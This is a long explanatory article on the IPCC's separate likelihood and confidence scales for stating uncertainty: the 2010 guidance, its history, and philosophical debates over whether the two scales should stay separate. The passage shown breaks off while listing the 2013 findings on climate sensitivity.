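# Likelihood and confidence as separate scales in IPCC reports, and their use in AI risk assessment

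## What the two scales are and how they came about

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses two scales of fixed terms, likelihood and confidence, to describe how certain its conclusions are. Each likelihood term stands for a range of probability, such as 66 to 100% for "likely". Confidence terms run from "very low" to "very high" and rate the evidence for a conclusion and the agreement about it, without using numbers. The current rules for both scales date from 2010.

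Researchers have since proposed linking the two scales more closely or replacing them with one. Bodies that assess other risks, including those of artificial intelligence, have to decide whether to adopt the two-scale system. Both debates depend on details of the 2010 rules that readers of the reports can easily miss.

### The IPCC and the need for shared terms

The United Nations Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization set up the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. Its authors are volunteers, whose task the IPCC describes as assessing the thousands of scientific papers published each year. They do no research for the reports. *Introduction to IPCC processes* (Ürge-Vorsatz, 2026) distinguishes a review, which summarises the literature critically, from an assessment, in which experts add their own judgement to data and models to inform policy. The IPCC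 needs a vocabulary for uncertainty because its assessments include this judgement.

The IPCC has three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and Working Group III covers mitigation, meaning ways to limit climate change. For the Sixth Assessment Report, published between 2021 and 2023, the groups had 234, 270 and 278 authors respectively, and drew on more than 14,000, 34,000 and 18,000 papers. Each group also produces a short Summary for Policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line at a meeting where they can devote much of their time to choosing between two adjectives.

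In IPCC reports, a finding is a conclusion that authors draw from the literature and label with an uncertainty term. Without shared definitions, a physicist with a hundred model runs and an economist with a dozen case studies would mean different things by "probable". IPCC (2010) says its guidance was written because common terms imply different things in different disciplines and languages. The IPCC therefore uses calibrated language, which consists of ordinary words that each have one defined meaning throughout a report.

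The IPCC's best-known finding shows the difference that defined terms made. In 1995 the IPCC wrote that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Readers could not tell from "suggests" how probable the IPCC thought this was. In 2007 Working Group I wrote that the rise in greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century, and it defined "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%.

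### Evidence, agreement and confidence

The four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules. Authors first make two judgments, regardless of which term they end up using.

One judgment concerns the evidence. Authors consider its type (theory, an understanding of mechanisms, observations, model results, expert judgement), amount, quality and consistency, and rate it "limited", "medium" or "robust". Evidence is generally most robust where several independent lines of high-quality evidence support the same conclusion. The other judgment concerns agreement, which authors rate "low", "medium" or "high". Agreement differs from consistency. For example, four studies may consistently report the same result, but experts in the field may doubt it because all four used the same poor data set.

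Evidence and agreement each have three levels, which gives a grid of nine cells. The table below shows what Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to write for each cell.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or a probability when possible; otherwise the summary terms | Confidence or a probability when possible; otherwise the summary terms | Confidence or a probability |
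| Medium agreement | No specific instruction | No specific instruction | Confidence or a probability when possible; otherwise the summary terms |
| Low agreement | The summary terms only | No specific instruction | Confidence or a probability when possible; otherwise the summary terms |

"Summary terms" here means the pair of ratings, as in "medium evidence, high agreement". The guidance gives no specific instruction for three of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement. One of these is medium evidence with medium agreement, which is probably common in a young field. Author teams have to decide for themselves whether it supports a confidence level.

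Confidence is a single rating of a finding's validity, with five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. Authors assign it by combining their judgments of evidence and agreement, and it rises as evidence becomes more robust and agreement increases. Mastrandrea and colleagues provide no formula for combining the two. They describe the relationship as flexible and allow different confidence levels for the same pair of summary terms. One chapter could therefore assign "medium confidence" to a finding with "medium evidence, high agreement", while another assigns "high confidence" to a finding with the same terms.

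The traceable account limits this discretion. It is a passage in the chapter where the authors explain how they reached the rating. It should describe the evidence and the agreement, and may also cover the standards of evidence they applied, how they reconciled conflicting lines of evidence, and their assumptions. A reader of the Summary for Policymakers who wants to know why a finding has only medium confidence has to find that passage in the chapter.

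Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that teams tend to converge on a view and then grow overconfident in it, and that they anchor on the numbers in the previous report. As one precaution, they suggest that each author write down an individual judgment before the discussion starts. They also say that authors should present findings with low or very low confidence only for areas of major concern, and should explain carefully why they present them.

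When IPCC authors write "high confidence", they are making a qualitative judgment about a body of literature. This is unrelated to the confidence level in statistics, such as the 95% in a 95% confidence interval, which is how often a statistical procedure captures the true value.

### The likelihood scale

Likelihood terms express a probability in words. This can be the probability that a single event occurs or that a quantity, such as a trend or a projected change, lies within a given range. Authors can base the probability on statistics, model runs or a formal survey of experts. This use of "likelihood" is unrelated to the likelihood function in statistics.

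| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (additional term) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (additional term) | more than 50–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (additional term) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

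The three additional terms come from the Fourth Assessment Report of 2007, and authors may use them when appropriate.

The terms on the likelihood scale overlap, although most people expect each term on a scale to start where its neighbour stops. Every interval above the middle extends to 100%, and every interval below it extends to zero. "Likely" (66 to 100%) therefore contains "very likely" (90 to 100%), which contains "virtually certain" (99 to 100%). An author who calls an outcome likely means that its probability is at least about two thirds, and it could be 95%.

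In practice readers can infer somewhat more than the table alone supports, because Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose the language that conveys the most information. A team able to defend a probability of 90% should therefore write "very likely". If it writes "likely" instead, a reader who knows the instruction may suspect that the team could not support the stronger term. This inference depends on the team having followed the instruction.

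The terms also come in matching pairs. If an outcome is likely, the alternatives combined are unlikely, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. (The boundaries of 66% and 33% add up to only 99%, but they are meant to be "fuzzy".) The pairing is useful because people's reactions depend on how a statement is framed. They react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and authors can avoid steering them by giving both figures.

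Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid teams from using "about as likely as not" for an outcome they know almost nothing about, though they may be drawn to it because it is the middle of the scale. The phrase means a probability between 33 and 66%, and a team that doesn't know enough to claim that should report its summary terms for evidence and agreement instead.

This prohibition exists because a probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it, which theorists call the weight of evidence. Suppose someone has tossed one coin ten thousand times and seen heads in about half the tosses, while nobody has ever tossed a second coin. A person may sensibly put the chance of heads at 50% for both, although only the first figure is based on a record of tosses. A likelihood term would convey the 50% for each coin but not this difference in evidence.

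Authors may state a finding as fact, without qualifiers, when it is beyond doubt. Governments care about the line between a fact and a near-certainty, as *Uncertainty* (O'Reilly, 2022) shows in its account of the 2021 meeting that approved the Working Group I summary. Saudi Arabia's delegate objected to the word "unequivocally" in the statement on human influence, and the group's co-chair, Valérie Masson-Delmotte, replied that it was a statement of fact. Germany's delegate asked why it was only "virtually certain", and not a fact, that land would keep warming more than the ocean surface. The report's authors answered that natural variability can be high in the near term or at low levels of warming.

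### How the two scales fit together

Three rules govern the combination, and much of the later dispute concerns their wording.

In most cases, according to Mastrandrea and colleagues, IPCC author teams will present "either a quantified measure of uncertainty or an assigned level of ...". The teams evaluate evidence and agreement for every key finding, but they can assign a probability only where the nature of the evidence allows it. Under some conditions they do not assign even a confidence level.

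A team should assign a likelihood only if it has high or very high confidence in the finding, and it may then omit the confidence term. Readers who haven't seen the guidance note therefore can't know that "very likely" without a confidence term in an IPCC report means the team judged the evidence and agreement good enough for high or very high confidence.

The remaining rule is that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". Medium confidence does not mean a 50% chance that the finding is true, and high confidence does not mean an 80% chance. The rule is meant to prevent people from conflating the two scales, either by reading a confidence term as a probability or by reading a likelihood term as a rating of the evidence.

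Two IPCC documents state the middle rule differently. The *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, by the co-chairs of the three working groups, says that authors should assign a probability "only" when confidence is high or very high. The guidance note lets authors omit the confidence level when it is high or very high, which makes sense only if they sometimes assign probabilities with lower confidence and then have to state it. A finding such as "likely, medium confidence" is therefore irregular by the co-chairs' summary but permissible on a natural reading of the note. Such double ratings also raise the question of what exactly the confidence term applies to.

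### How precisely authors may state a finding

Mastrandrea and colleagues list six situations, labelled A to F, according to how much a report's authors know about the quantity in question. The more they know, the more precise the statement they may make. The table illustrates all six with a finding about the late-summer flow of an imaginary glacier-fed river, the Orsel, in 2050 compared with today, under one stated emissions path.

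| Criterion | What the authors know | What they attach | The finding in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or not measurable | Summary terms; no confidence level | Flow could rise or fall (limited evidence, low agreement) |
| B | The direction of change, but hardly its size | Confidence when possible; otherwise summary terms | Flow will fall (medium confidence) |
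| C | The order of magnitude | Confidence when possible; otherwise summary terms | Flow will fall by tens of per cent (medium confidence) |
| D | A range | Likelihood or probability when possible; otherwise confidence only | Flow will fall by 20 to 50% (medium confidence) |
| E | A probability for an event or a range of outcomes | Likelihood; confidence should be high or very high, and may go unstated | Flow will very likely fall by more than 20% |
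| F | A full probability distribution | Percentiles or a graph; confidence as under E | The median fall is 34%, with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of 22 to 48% |

At first, the team has two short studies that contradict each other. Warming melts more ice, which feeds the river until the glaciers have shrunk too far to supply it, and nobody has measured how much ice is left. Under criterion A, the team gives no confidence level. It explains what determines the river's flow and describes the conditions under which the flow would rise or fall.

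Then a survey team measures the glaciers and finds them thin, and river gauges show that the meltwater has already passed its peak, so the direction of change is now known. The author team moves to criterion B and has to explain in its traceable account why it does not expect the opposite change. A first hydrological model gives a decline in the tens of per cent, which satisfies criterion C. The result depends heavily on what the modellers assume about future snowfall, so the author team also rates its confidence in that assumption.

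Five more models follow, and their results lie between 20 and 50%. All the models treat debris-covered ice in the same way, so if that treatment is wrong, they are all wrong. Doubt about whether the model or framework is right, rather than about the values that go into it, is called structural uncertainty. Agreement among the models does not reduce it, and Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that experts tend to underestimate it. The team decides that it cannot defend a probability for the range, so it does not call the range "likely" and prints a confidence level instead, as criterion D allows. It also explains what sets the outer limits of 20 and 50%.

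In the next round, other groups build models on different principles, and both kinds of model reproduce the decline that the gauges have recorded. The team now has high confidence, so it writes "very likely" under criterion E and leaves out the confidence term. It may add that a fall of more than 50% is very unlikely, since Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report on the extremes too. Once the evidence supports a full distribution, criterion F applies, and the reader can see that the middle of the distribution lies near 34%. The phrase "very likely" did not include that information, and it fitted any probability from 90% upwards.

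Medium confidence appears under B, C and D, although the evidence kept improving, because confidence attaches to a particular statement and each new statement claimed more than the one before it. With the evidence available at D, the team could have gone back to the plain claim that flow will fall and given it high confidence. Authors can therefore raise a rating by claiming less, but Mastrandrea and colleagues warn them against findings "so general that they lose substantive meaning".

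The other is that the reader sees a rating of the evidence up to D, but a probability from E onwards. A reader comparing "20 to 50% (medium confidence)" with "very likely more than 20%" has no common scale for the two, and must know the rule about unstated confidence to see that the second is judged to be better supported.

Not every finding reaches the final stage. Some of the most important quantities in climate science reached the stage of ranges long ago, such as equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Observations, models and records of past climates all supply estimates of it. But much of what Working Group III assesses, such as whether a policy instrument works across different countries, may never yield a probability. When one finding depends on another, authors should rate the two separately. For example, the fall in the Orsel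 depends on how far the region warms, so the team can be very sure of what a given warming would do to the river and much less sure that the warming will occur.

### From numerical to qualitative confidence

Before 2000, the IPCC's working groups had no common rules for describing uncertainty. O'Reilly recounts that only Working Group I used uncertainty terms in the First Assessment Report (1990), and that it kept close to the probabilistic statements familiar to modellers. In the Second Assessment Report (1995), most Working Group II chapters gave levels of confidence in their executive summaries.

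Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the IPCC's first common guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment Report. In their confidence scale, "high confidence" meant a probability of 67 to 95% that a statement was correct. Working Groups I and II adopted the guidance, with each chapter team adapting it to its own literature, but Working Group III did not. New guidance in 2005, for the Fourth Assessment Report, kept a numerical confidence scale but changed the numbers. "High" now meant about 8 chances in 10 of being correct, and "very high" meant at least 9 in 10.

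In the 2005 guidance, confidence concerned whether the underlying data, model or analysis was correct, and likelihood concerned whether a specific outcome would occur. However, "very high confidence" and "very likely" both came with a figure of 90% or more, so a reader who saw one phrase in the Working Group II report and the other in the Working Group I report could reasonably have taken them for synonyms.

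The working groups added to the confusion by choosing different scales. Working Group I relied mostly on likelihood, Working Group II used a mixture of confidence and likelihood, and Working Group III used neither, preferring phrases such as "high agreement, much evidence". The co-chairs of all three groups discussed the problem at a meeting at Jasper Ridge, California, in July 2010. In its account of the meeting, the IPCC conceded that the dividing line among the measures "was not completely clear" and that this had confused readers.

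Outside criticism arrived the following month. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, published an independent review of the IPCC on 30 August 2010 and devoted a chapter to its treatment of evidence and uncertainty. Six recommendations came out of it:

- All three working groups should use the scale of evidence and agreement in their summaries, with a probability scale as a supplement where appropriate.
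- Lead authors should give a traceable account of how they arrived at their ratings.
- Authors should assign probabilities only to well-defined outcomes, only with sufficient evidence, and with a statement of the basis.
- Authors should not use the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes.
- The IPCC should state its likelihood terms in numbers as well as words.
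- Where practical, authors should use formal procedures to elicit probabilities from experts.

The objection to ill-defined outcomes is the most fundamental. A probability needs an event that can turn out to have happened or not. If authors write that there are "8 chances in 10" that climate change will seriously affect a region, the number makes the claim look precise, but no later observation can settle whether they were right because "seriously" has no threshold.

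The IPCC finished its new guidance that November, and the co-chairs answered the recommendations one by one in an accompanying comparison. The largest change was to the confidence scale, which kept its five terms but no longer assigned numbers to them. The co-chairs wrote that this would prevent anyone from interpreting confidence levels as subjective probabilities. They also required authors to evaluate evidence and agreement for every key finding and to provide a traceable account, and told them more explicitly to base likelihood on quantitative analysis.

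The IPCC departed from the council's view on one point. The council had favoured Working Group III's approach, in which everyone would use the terms for evidence and agreement, and probabilities would be optional. The IPCC made evidence and agreement the common basis but added the reworked confidence scale on top, so authors still had three vocabularies to choose from. One argument for adding it was that, as O'Reilly notes, the terms for evidence and agreement help readers see what the authors' judgment rests on but do not convey how likely the authors think an outcome is.

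Removing the numbers from the confidence scale ended the conflict between two sets of percentages, but it also changed what the existing terms meant. In Working Group II's 2007 report, "high confidence" meant about 8 chances in 10, while in its 2014 report the same phrase had no numerical value. The co-chairs claimed that the change would prevent readers from interpreting confidence as probability, but they offered no test of this.

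### The Sixth and Seventh Assessments

The IPCC did not revise the guidance for its next report, the Sixth Assessment. O'Reilly reports that its authors worked from the 2010 note. In *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of the special reports published between the Fifth and Sixth Assessments, Janzwood noted that the framework had not changed since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remained unclear.

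Authors are probably preparing the Seventh Assessment under the 2010 rules, but the best evidence for this is indirect. In February 2026 the IPCC held two workshops side by side at the University of Reading, one on engaging diverse knowledge systems, such as Indigenous knowledge, and one on methods of assessment. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), the briefing paper for participants, cites the 2010 note and reproduces its grid to explain how authors qualify their findings. In her slides for the same event, Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the IPCC, listed confidence language among the requirements of an assessment. Neither document is an instruction to authors, and neither rules out a supplement or a revised note.

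The methods workshop might have changed this. According to the IPCC's *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025), its aim was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen established practices "including uncertainty assessments". In a systematic review, researchers search for, select and appraise all the research on a narrow question, using a procedure fixed in advance. The IPCC wanted the results before the authors' first meeting, then expected in late 2025, because it had found that changes in procedure are harder to apply once work has begun.

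It is not clear what the methods workshop recommended on uncertainty. The University of Reading reports that both workshops produced recommendations for the IPCC to consider. But IPCC (2026), published in June, covers only the workshop on diverse knowledge systems, and its recommendations cover topics such as the nomination of experts, the discovery and assessment of knowledge, and partnerships. Its editors stress that these are recommendations, not decisions. The report doesn't show whether the methods workshop endorsed the 2010 scales or wanted them changed.

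The briefing paper does give some idea of what was under discussion. Its section on evidence synthesis describes GRADE, a scheme from the health sciences for judging how certain a body of evidence is. Assessors who use GRADE typically look at five things:

- the risk of bias in the studies;
- inconsistency between their results;
- indirectness, meaning that the studies address a somewhat different question from the one at issue;
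- imprecision;
- publication bias, the tendency of journals to print some results and not others.

The section describes such schemes as "complementary" to the IPCC guidance and sees room for more detailed supplementary guidance on particular lines of evidence. That would make the step from evidence to confidence more precise, where the 2010 note leaves most to discretion, without changing the two scales. The IPCC neither endorsed nor reviewed the paper, and each section represents the views of its own writers.

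In a January 2026 working paper, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues try to make the existing guidance workable for research on whether climate policies succeed. That field had little part in the numerical tradition of Working Group I. Michael Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 note, is a co-author of the paper.

Working Group I, at least, has little time left for any change. The workshops took place about four months later than the IPCC had proposed, and the IPCC scheduled expert review of that group's first draft from 10 August to 2 October (IPCC, 2026). The other two groups may have longer. In March 2026 governments postponed the review of the IPCC's general procedures to later sessions. *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that in October they failed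 for the sixth time since 2024 to agree when the three working groups should publish.

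## The case for keeping likelihood and confidence separate

The main argument for two scales is that a probability and the evidence behind it can change independently. A likelihood term conveys only the probability, so authors need a second term for the evidence. Philosophers have developed this argument in several ways and disagree about what each scale measures.

### Keynes and the weight of evidence

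The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way people have more evidence to base it on. He called the amount of evidence "weight".

Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, another has never been tested, and a gambler gives each a 50% chance of landing heads. If the gambler must bet on the next toss, there is no reason to prefer either coin, but the difference in evidence matters once the gambler has other options. It could be worth paying for twenty trial tosses of the untested coin, because it may turn out to be badly biased, but twenty more tosses of the tested coin would reveal almost nothing. Likewise, a government that knows a probability rests on little evidence can pay for more research first, or choose a measure that it can reverse.

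Equilibrium climate sensitivity is a real example. The IPCC gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013, departing from it only in 2007, when it raised the lower end to 2 °C. The research behind the range grew a great deal over those years, and by 2013 researchers could estimate sensitivity from several sources. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) lists these as past climates, recent warming trends, the effects of volcanic eruptions and the theory built into climate models. A reader who saw only the range could wrongly conclude that the evidence had not improved since 1990. The IPCC used the confidence scale to record the progress, assigning the range "high confidence" in 2013.

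The example is slightly weaker than it looks. The IPCC had not yet defined its likelihood terms when it published the 1990 and 1995 reports, so nobody can say what probability their authors gave the range. A strict comparison can use only the 2001 and 2013 reports, in which the IPCC called the same range "likely".

Keynes's argument also supports having a second scale more than it supports the IPCC's particular one. According to *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of one proposal for reforming the scales, Keynes had at least two notions of weight, and neither included the quality or diversity of the evidence. IPCC authors consider quality and diversity, along with agreement, when they rate confidence. Harris (2021) adds in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* that nobody can directly measure weight in any of Keynes's senses. The IPCC doesn't try to, and leaves the confidence rating to its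 authors' judgement.

### Two readings of "very likely"

In *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, Wüthrich (2016) interpreted the framework using IPCC documents and the practice of IPCC authors. This work led to a distinction between two readings of the scales, which Janzwood later used to analyse the special reports.

On the substitutional reading, both scales measure how strongly authors believe a finding. Authors use likelihood terms when they have numbers and confidence terms when they don't. "Very high confidence" then means about the same as "very likely" or "extremely likely", much as it did under the 2005 numerical confidence scale.

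On the non-substitutional reading, authors use a likelihood term to report a result from within a study, a model or a group of models, and a confidence term to judge that result from outside. Wüthrich calls likelihood an "intra-finding" judgement and confidence a "meta-judgement". He thinks IPCC authors follow this reading in most cases.

The IPCC's 2019 Special Report on the Ocean and Cryosphere in a Changing Climate, for example, states that Arctic sea ice extent "very likely" decreased in every month of the year between 1979 and 2018. On the substitutional reading, this means its authors were at least 90% sure of the decrease after considering everything that might be wrong. They could have written "very high confidence" instead, and using both terms would have been repetitive.

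On the non-substitutional reading, "very likely" means that an analysis of the ice record produced a probability of at least 90%. The analysis could still be faulty. Researchers infer ice extent from microwave radiation measured by satellites, and they have to join the records of several successive instruments. If they joined two records badly, the analysis could give a high probability to a decline that was partly an artefact of the join. The authors therefore have to decide separately whether to trust the analysis, and "very likely" doesn't convey what they decided.

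Suppose the authors come to doubt the joins. Under the substitutional reading, they would weaken "very likely" to "likely". Readers could not tell from "likely" whether the instruments were in doubt or the ice varied so much from year to year that the trend was hard to establish. More years of measurement would help with natural variability, but a doubt about the instruments calls for an independent check. Under the non-substitutional reading, the authors would keep "very likely" and add "medium confidence", so readers would know where the problem was. This is the best practical argument for separate scales, because it doesn't depend on any theory of what weight is.

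Janzwood points out that the non-substitutional reading is itself ambiguous, because the authors' outside judgement may concern either the quality of the analysis or the truth of the finding. For Arctic sea ice the two nearly coincide, since a sound analysis that gives a probability of at least 90% is a strong reason to believe in the decline. They differ when a finding is rated "more likely than not". If a model gives an outcome a 55% chance, authors may trust the model completely but can't reasonably have high confidence that the outcome will occur.

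Even on a charitable interpretation of the framework, Wüthrich found three substantial conceptual problems and traced them to untenable assumptions about how to combine evidence.

### Confidence as resilience

Anyone who keeps the scales separate has to explain what each one measures. Roger Jones, a lead author of three IPCC assessments, called likelihood "ontological" and confidence "epistemological". Harris takes him to mean that a likelihood term describes an objective chance, a feature of the world like the bias of a coin, and that a confidence term describes how sure the authors are that they have the chance right.

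Treating likelihood as an objective chance works for coins but not for climate sensitivity, which has a single unknown value. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* points out that researchers' published probability distributions for it reflect gaps in their knowledge and methods, not physical randomness. Mastrandrea and colleagues also encourage author teams to obtain subjective probabilities from experts, and these are not objective chances either.

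In *Philosophy and Climate Science* (2018), the philosopher Eric Winsberg interprets both scales in terms of belief. As Harris presents his account, a likelihood term gives the range of probabilities that a report's authors accept as rational given the evidence. A confidence term indicates how resilient that range is, meaning how likely it is to stay the same as new evidence arrives.

The two coins show what resilience means in numbers. Suppose the gambler at first treats every possible bias as equally probable. The probability of heads on the next toss is then

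(heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2).

This gives 501/1,002 for the tested coin and 1/2 for the untested coin, so both start at 50%. If both coins then land heads ten times in a row, the probability rises to 511/1,012, or about 50.5%, for the tested coin and to 11/12, or about 92%, for the untested coin. The thousand earlier tosses did not change the tested coin's starting probability, but they made it much less sensitive to new tosses.

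Winsberg describes confidence as a kind of second-order probability, a probability about a probability, although Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to interpret it probabilistically. Winsberg still approves of the IPCC's decision to keep the confidence scale qualitative, because there are no obvious rules for using second-order probabilities in decisions.

Harris doubts that the coin example carries over to climate science. She argues that in the cases philosophers use to connect weight with resilience, people's beliefs always depend on an objective chance, such as the bias of a coin, which further trials gradually reveal, so these cases don't show that the connection holds where no chance is involved. She also asks how authors could judge the resilience of their own beliefs, and why the amount of evidence would help them do it.

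The history of climate sensitivity gives some support to her doubts. The likely range hardly moved while the evidence was comparatively limited, and the IPCC narrowed it to 2.5 to 4 °C in 2021, when it had more lines of evidence than ever. An estimate can therefore last a long time even if little evidence supported it at first, so authors who rate the evidence and authors who predict stability could reach different ratings. This one case does not refute Winsberg, because he is concerned with how resilient authors should expect a probability to be.

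### What the IPCC's probabilities consist of

Dethier shows that the IPCC uses the same likelihood terms for the two main kinds of probability in statistics, frequentist and Bayesian. A frequentist probability describes how often a procedure would give a certain result over many repetitions. A Bayesian probability describes a degree of belief, which researchers obtain by revising a prior distribution in light of data.

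In 2013, for example, the IPCC found that greenhouse gases had "likely" contributed between 0.5 and 1.3 °C of warming from 1951 to 2010. The range came from two studies that used frequentist 90% intervals. Over many repetitions, 90% of such intervals contain the true value, but this doesn't mean that a particular interval has a 90% probability of containing it. Confusing the two is a well-known statistical fallacy. The same report took its range for climate sensitivity from Bayesian studies.

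The IPCC's 2021 report mixed Bayesian and frequentist probability in a single finding about how much warming humans had caused by 2010–2019. A Bayesian study gave 0.89 to 1.17 °C, a frequentist study gave 0.92 to 1.30 °C, and a third study gave 0.94 to 1.22 °C. The IPCC took the smallest range, in tenths of a degree, that contained all three. It called this range, 0.8 to 1.3 °C, "likely", although it is neither a frequentist nor a Bayesian interval.

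Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood has only a "thin" meaning. It is a score between 0 and 1 for how compatible a claim is with the evidence, according to the method that the report's authors consider best. This interpretation makes the IPCC's practice consistent, but it means that readers cannot infer from the terms how often such findings turn out to be wrong. Readers should also be very careful about using the probabilities to calculate the expected costs of a policy.

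If a likelihood is only a score from the best available method, readers also need to know how good that method is. The two studies of greenhouse gas warming illustrate the problem. The researchers used regression to divide the observed change among its causes:

observed change = β₁ × (effect of cause 1) + β₂ × (effect of cause 2) + … + natural variability.

Each β is the strength of one cause, such as greenhouse gases. In a standard regression, researchers treat the effects in brackets as known. Here they had to estimate them, usually with climate models, so they added an error term to each effect. They also had to estimate the size of the error. No perfect method exists for that, and the two studies used different methods.

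The studies implied that the range of 0.5 to 1.3 °C was "very likely", but the IPCC authors lowered the likelihood to "likely" to account for "residual sources of uncertainty". The published term therefore included their own judgement of the methods. This is a problem for the strict non-substitutional reading, on which authors use a likelihood term only to report what a study found.

Dethier proposes a rule for deciding which scale should reflect a neglected source of uncertainty. If authors are reasonably sure that it would weaken the support for a finding, they should lower the likelihood. If they don't know how it would affect the result, they should keep the likelihood unchanged and lower their confidence. With the sea ice record, authors who knew that a bad join exaggerated the decline would lower the likelihood from "very likely", while authors who knew only that the join was unreliable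 would lower their confidence. Dethier acknowledges that IPCC authors don't follow this rule consistently.

He also describes the drawbacks of abandoning the two-tier system. All the statistical methods involve idealisations, so authors cannot present the results accurately without some qualification. Anyone who considers the methods too flawed to use even with qualifications could give up numerical evaluation, or rely on experts to supply the numbers directly. Dethier doesn't rule out either option, but he thinks critics of the two scales have to defend one of them.

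### The problem of the high-confidence rule

The rule that reserves likelihood terms for findings with high or very high confidence is a serious problem for this case. A finding with a likelihood term can have only two of the five confidence levels, and readers often can't tell which, because authors may omit the level. Under this rule, authors would give a probability for the tested coin but not for the untested one. Reports would hardly ever contain equal probabilities based on unequal evidence, which is the situation that motivates having two scales.

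Harris argues that the rule also conflicts with the accounts of Jones and Winsberg. Suppose someone has medium confidence that a coin is strongly biased towards heads. Under the rule, they cannot say that heads is "very likely". Writing "the coin will land heads (medium confidence)" would misreport their view, because their medium confidence is about the bias, not the outcome of a toss.

Her example against Winsberg is a 2013 IPCC finding, given with "low confidence", that thawing permafrost would release 50 to 250 billion tonnes of carbon this century on a high-emissions path. If confidence is the resilience of a probability, readers need to know which probability the IPCC had in mind. The IPCC gave none, so it could have meant that the release was anything from likely to virtually certain to fall within that range.

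A defender can reply that the confidence rating is mainly a threshold for deciding whether to give a probability at all. On this view, the untested coin should not get a number, because readers would treat a printed 50% the same way whichever coin it described. A likelihood term would still show readers that the evidence had passed the threshold.

This reply gives authors a good reason to assess the evidence before they quantify anything. It also partly answers Harris's coin example, because a team that isn't allowed to write "very likely" can make a less precise claim, such as "the coin favours heads (medium confidence)", as criterion B of the guidance allows. The reply doesn't help with the permafrost range, which still has no stated probability.

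The threshold is much less useful to readers. When they see a likelihood term, all they learn about the evidence is that it was good enough to support one, and only if they know the rule. A missing likelihood term is harder to interpret, because the authors may have had weak evidence or good evidence of a kind that doesn't yield probabilities. Authors can also meet the threshold by writing "likely" instead of "very likely", and readers will see only the weaker term.

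Some findings carry both ratings, contrary to the co-chairs' strict version of the rule. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, discuss one from 2013, in which the IPCC called 1983–2012 "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, with "medium confidence". Readers could not have worked out the confidence rating from the likelihood rating. Separate scales are therefore most useful in findings that this version of the rule would exclude.

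### Janzwood's three clarifications

Janzwood wanted to improve the guidance without replacing it. He recommended that the IPCC explicitly adopt the non-substitutional reading, and he proposed three clarifications:

- Authors should connect each likelihood term to the analysis that produced it. One 2019 finding already did this. Its authors gave a "very likely" range of 1.39 to 1.66 °C for warming over land and specified that it came from the single longest and most extensive dataset.
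- The guidance and the Summary for Policymakers should both state that a likelihood term always implies high confidence in the quality of the analysis. If authors have only medium or low confidence in a model, they should describe its results with confidence terms or with the summary terms for evidence and agreement.
- Nobody should assume that a likelihood term on its own conveys a judgement about the finding as a whole. Authors should add a confidence term for that purpose. If two terms in one sentence would confuse readers, authors can attach the confidence term to a general claim and present the likelihood as evidence for it.

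For Arctic sea ice, the authors might then write that ice has declined throughout the year (high confidence), and add that an analysis of the satellite record found that a decrease in every month was very likely. Readers would know that the probability came from that analysis, that the authors trusted it, and what they concluded overall.

The proposals on the quality of the analysis and on the finding as a whole partly solve the problem of the high-confidence rule by dividing confidence into two judgements. Confidence in the analysis would remain a threshold, but the IPCC would explain it to readers. Confidence in the finding could take any of the five levels, even next to a likelihood term, because other evidence may conflict with the analysis. The division also removes the ambiguity that Janzwood found in the non-substitutional reading.

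Authors may not always be able to connect a likelihood term to one analysis. The range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C for human-caused warming came from three studies with different methods, and the authors chose the word "likely" themselves. They could name all three studies, but none of the studies produced that probability. Under the proposal, policymakers who want the authors' own overall probability for an outcome would also not find it in the report, because likelihood terms would only describe the results of particular analyses and confidence terms would have no numerical meaning.

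## The case for rating confidence in a probability range

Under Janzwood's clarifications, the two scales would describe different things. In 2018, *Climate Change Assessments*, by Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill, proposed connecting the scales instead. A confidence term would rate a whole probability statement, such as "the chance that sensitivity exceeds 6 °C is at most 10%", rather than the outcome alone.

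"Medium confidence" would then mean that the evidence and agreement give medium support to the 10% limit. The same evidence might give stronger support to a looser limit, such as 33%, and the authors could report both. The proposal keeps both scales but specifies what the confidence term applies to when a finding has both ratings.

### The conflict in the 2013 findings on climate sensitivity

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report made three findings about equilibrium climate sensitivity in 2013:

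- It is likely between 1.5 and 4.5 °C (high confidence).
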